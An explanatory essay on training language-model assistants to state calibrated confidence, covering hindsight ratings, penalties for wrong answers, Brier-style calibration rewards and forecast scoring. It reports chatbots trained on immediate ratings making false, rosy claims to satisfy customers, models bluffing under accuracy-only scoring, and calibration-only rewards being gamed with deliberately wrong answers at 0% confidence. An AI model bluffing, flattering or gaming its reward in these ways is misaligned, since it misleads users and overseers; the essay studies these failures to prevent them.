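Training for retention slightly favours an assistant that bluffs when users discover one error in ten, but clearly favours one that hedges when they discover half. The same training signal can therefore reward bluffing in subjects where mistakes are hard for users to find and hedging in subjects where they are easy to find.

Delayed signals also make it hard to identify which answer was at fault. The players who saw five confident errors in rounds 11 to 15 kept betting less for dozens of later rounds, even though the AI's confidence was a good guide in those rounds. If a developer had trained on those later bets, the training would have penalized accurate, well-calibrated answers for mistakes the assistant had already stopped making. A developer training on the average bet could tell that something had gone wrong, but not that those five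 answers were the cause.

Standard calibration measures might not reveal the fault either. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed some players nine confident errors and others none, but report nearly identical expected calibration errors for the two sets of questions, because a few errors among 60 answers hardly changed the average. A developer who trains on users' long-term reactions would therefore need to measure separately how often the most confident answers are wrong before and after training.

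## Feedback from scored outcomes

Users' distrust restrains an assistant only if they discover its mistakes. A developer can look for the mistakes first by finding out how an answer turned out, then either telling the rater or scoring the answer directly. The hindsight study by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of telling the rater. It compared chatbots trained on ratings given before the outcome with chatbots trained on ratings given after it.

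### Ratings before and after the purchase

In each simulated conversation, a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the table of prices and features, so the customer had to ask about them. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and bought one of the products or none. It then compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service. In the immediate condition, it made this comparison right after the purchase decision. In the hindsight condition, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

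The researchers also calculated each customer's actual gain. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their actual gains fell below zero. When training used hindsight ratings, satisfaction and gains rose together.

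Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each half a different kind of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
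|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real gain (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have judged the chatbots equally good, since a gap of 0.05 could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings did not correlate significantly with what they gained.

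The study has limits as evidence about people's ratings. A language model supplied all the training feedback, and people only tested the trained chatbots. The human test covered only shopping, although simulations of restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have known to blame a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable television.

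Hindsight also corrected a broader fault than overconfidence. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings made false claims, like the one about 8K televisions described earlier, even though the correct information was in its table. Hindsight discouraged false and rosy claims, but it's less clear how it would affect an assistant that doesn't know the answer and has to decide how sure to sound.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when the assistant's own model of the world generates them, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can change them. This removes a reason to mislead people, but it can't correct errors in that model. If the assistant estimates a 95% chance that the central bank will hold its rate, when the true chance is 80%, it would simulate a hold 95% of the time and be rewarded for claiming 95%.

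### How marking can reward a guess

Scoring answers against real outcomes can correct such errors, but it can also reward bluffing if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best policy under such scoring, however uncertain the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right and abstaining has none.

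According to OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, o4-mini answered 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school exams do. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with a chance p of being right earns on average

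p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the 3 as a 2. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would average −0.51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. Under Liang and colleagues' measure of real gain, a customer considering the cheapest suitable product should likewise buy only if it is more than 50% likely to be suitable.

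In the central bank question, where a hold has an 80% chance, predicting a hold earns 0.2 points on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If the penalty is 9, it loses 1 point on average, so the assistant should say it doesn't know. Predicting a cut loses points on average at all three penalties. With no penalty, predicting a cut earns 0.2 points on average, which is still better than saying "I don't know".

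Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These are the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Same, with safeguard |
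|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard cut errors in every model. A developer would still reject it if judged on accuracy, but would adopt it if judged by the stated rule.

Stating the rule didn't make the models follow it well. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher.

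A developer can also build the rule into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But such a penalty affects only whether the assistant answers. With a threshold of 75%, the assistant does best to answer whether it is 76% or 99% likely to be right, so it has no reason to sound less sure at 76%.

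### Scoring the stated confidence

To reward honest confidence, a developer can apply every threshold at once. Suppose an assistant gives an answer with confidence q. A program submits the answer at every threshold below q and replies "I don't know" at every threshold above it. To keep the scores finite, use an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Doubling both and subtracting 1 gives

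right: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −q²

In both cases, the reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links thresholds to the Brier score in this way.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on the same reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

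p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score itself, the best policy is to state the true chance, which here earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the best answer to give is the likeliest one. For the central bank, with an 80% chance of a hold, the average rewards are:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 80% | 0.64 |
| Hold | 100% | 0.60 |
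| Hold | 60% | 0.60 |
| Cut | 20% | 0.04 |
| Cut | 60% | −0.12 |
| Cut | 100% | −0.60 |

The confident outlier answer scores lowest. An outlier would score highest only if it were the more likely answer given everything the assistant knew, even if few people agreed with it.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared gap alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing, while a model that honestly stated 80% confidence would lose 0.16 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained only for calibration could be exploited this way.

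Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared gap. The logarithmic score, for example, gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalties have no upper limit. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence gets 0. Nonsense scores higher until the best answer has about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies more broadly which confidence rewards resist such gaming.

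### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy on correctness alone. They tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

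| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error (points) | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The copy trained on correctness was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, which suggests that it claimed almost complete certainty on every question. Its confidence did not indicate which answers were right. The copy trained with RLCR gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10, and its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for training on correctness.

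RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 9 points. Asking the correctness-trained model to write one lowered its error only to 34 points.

The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. An error of 21 points is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave contradictory answers with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. The reward also scored only the number the model reported, so an assistant could learn to report 60% when asked for a figure and still write "The bank will hold its rate" in ordinary conversation.

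*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when overconfident models are trained this way, the changes that improve accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve calibration. This is consistent with the formula, which shows that the best policy is both accurate and well calibrated, but not how easily training will find it. The paper proposes DCPO, a method that rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by also using the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

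Another obstacle is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If it says 95% in every attempt, training can't reward it for saying 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming problems, stated confidence clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training with RLCR or DCPO. The paper trains a direct readout of the model's confidence instead of having the model write a number, and reports better accuracy and calibration. These results all concern questions whose answers a program can check.

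### Learning from resolved forecasts

In principle, a developer could use the same reward for forecasts by waiting for events to happen or by asking about events that took place after the model's training data ends. In the second case, the developer has to keep later news out of any search results the model receives.

A forecast's outcome is a noisier signal than an answer key. Suppose a central bank has an 80% chance of holding its rate, and one forecast says 80% while another says 100%. If the bank holds, they score 0.96 and 1.00. If it cuts, they score −0.64 and −1.00. The 80% forecast scores 0.04 higher on average, but the overconfident one scores higher four times out of five. It takes about 64 independent forecasts like these before the expected gap is twice its standard error, which would take eight years for a bank that meets eight times a year. Asking about many different events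 is quicker, although forecasts of related events tend to be wrong together.

The training algorithm can also reintroduce competition between answers, even when the score is proper. RLCR and similar methods typically use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

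With only the two forecasts above in the group, the division makes a win by 0.04 count as much as a win by 0.36. The forecast of 100% wins 80% of the time, so training would favour it, as a winner-take-all contest between two forecasters does. Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, and the honest forecast scores better on average. The effect is less simple in larger groups, and Damani and colleagues achieved low calibration error on HotpotQA with a modified version of GRPO, which shows that training can avoid the problem on questions of fact. But a developer can't assume that a proper score will stay proper after the algorithm rescales it.

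### Questions that outcomes can't settle

Many requests have no outcome that anyone can score. There is no answer key for whether a poem is moving, and a person who takes an assistant's advice to leave a job never learns how staying would have gone. Even a factually correct answer can be useless if it misreads the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

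Developers still need someone to judge the answers to such requests, and that judgement brings back any bias in favour of a confident tone. Training on checkable questions might help with the rest, but the calibration error of 21 points outside HotpotQA suggests that it wouldn't help enough. The other datasets were also checkable, so the error is weak evidence about advice or poetry.

Long delays create a similar gap. A forecast about 2050 can't be scored in time to train an assistant in use today, and simulated outcomes reproduce the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

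Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the outcome is known quickly. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 0% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0001. That increase is almost undetectable in training, but the difference between 0% and 1% could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy insurance. The logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happened, but unbounded penalties also make deliberate nonsense advantageous under the combined reward.

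### When a lucky outlier looks skilled

Rare events can also make poor forecasters look good. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. Because such events are rare, a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to a single clue predicts them often and will sometimes be right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that awards for forecaster of the year could go to a series of cranks.

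Suppose, with invented numbers, that extreme events occur in five of 100 quarters. A bold forecaster predicts an extreme event in 30 of those quarters and is right four times. A careful forecaster predicts one in just two quarters and is right once. The bold forecaster has four times as many successes, but was wrong in 27 quarters, with 26 false alarms and one miss, while the careful forecaster was wrong in only five.

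Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. They examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation (Warwick Business School, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*). The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

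Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee high inflation in the last period. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

These records cover two people over a short time, and poor judgement isn't the only possible explanation. Denrell says he chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, unlike pundits who need television ratings. But the newspaper ranked them, and a ranking can reward forecasters for making more extreme predictions than they believe. Either way, a successful extreme forecast was a poor reason to trust the same person's next one.

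The mistake is counting only the hits. The Brier score would rank the two invented forecasters correctly if it covered all 100 quarters. If it covered only the quarters with an extreme event, the loss for a forecast probability q would always be (1 − q)², and the best policy would be to predict an extreme event with certainty every quarter.

A developer could make this mistake by drawing training questions from the news. Newspapers rarely cover the many crashes that could have happened but didn't, so questions based on their reports would reward an assistant for predicting crashes. To avoid this, the developer has to choose the questions before knowing the outcomes and score all of them, including the ones where nothing happened.

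Human raters who learn a single outcome may make the same mistake. Denrell reports that some economists gained a reputation as sages after one or two of their contrarian forecasts came true, although most of their forecasts were wrong. Raters who saw only that a confident prediction of a rate cut had come true could favour bold outliers more than raters who knew no outcome.
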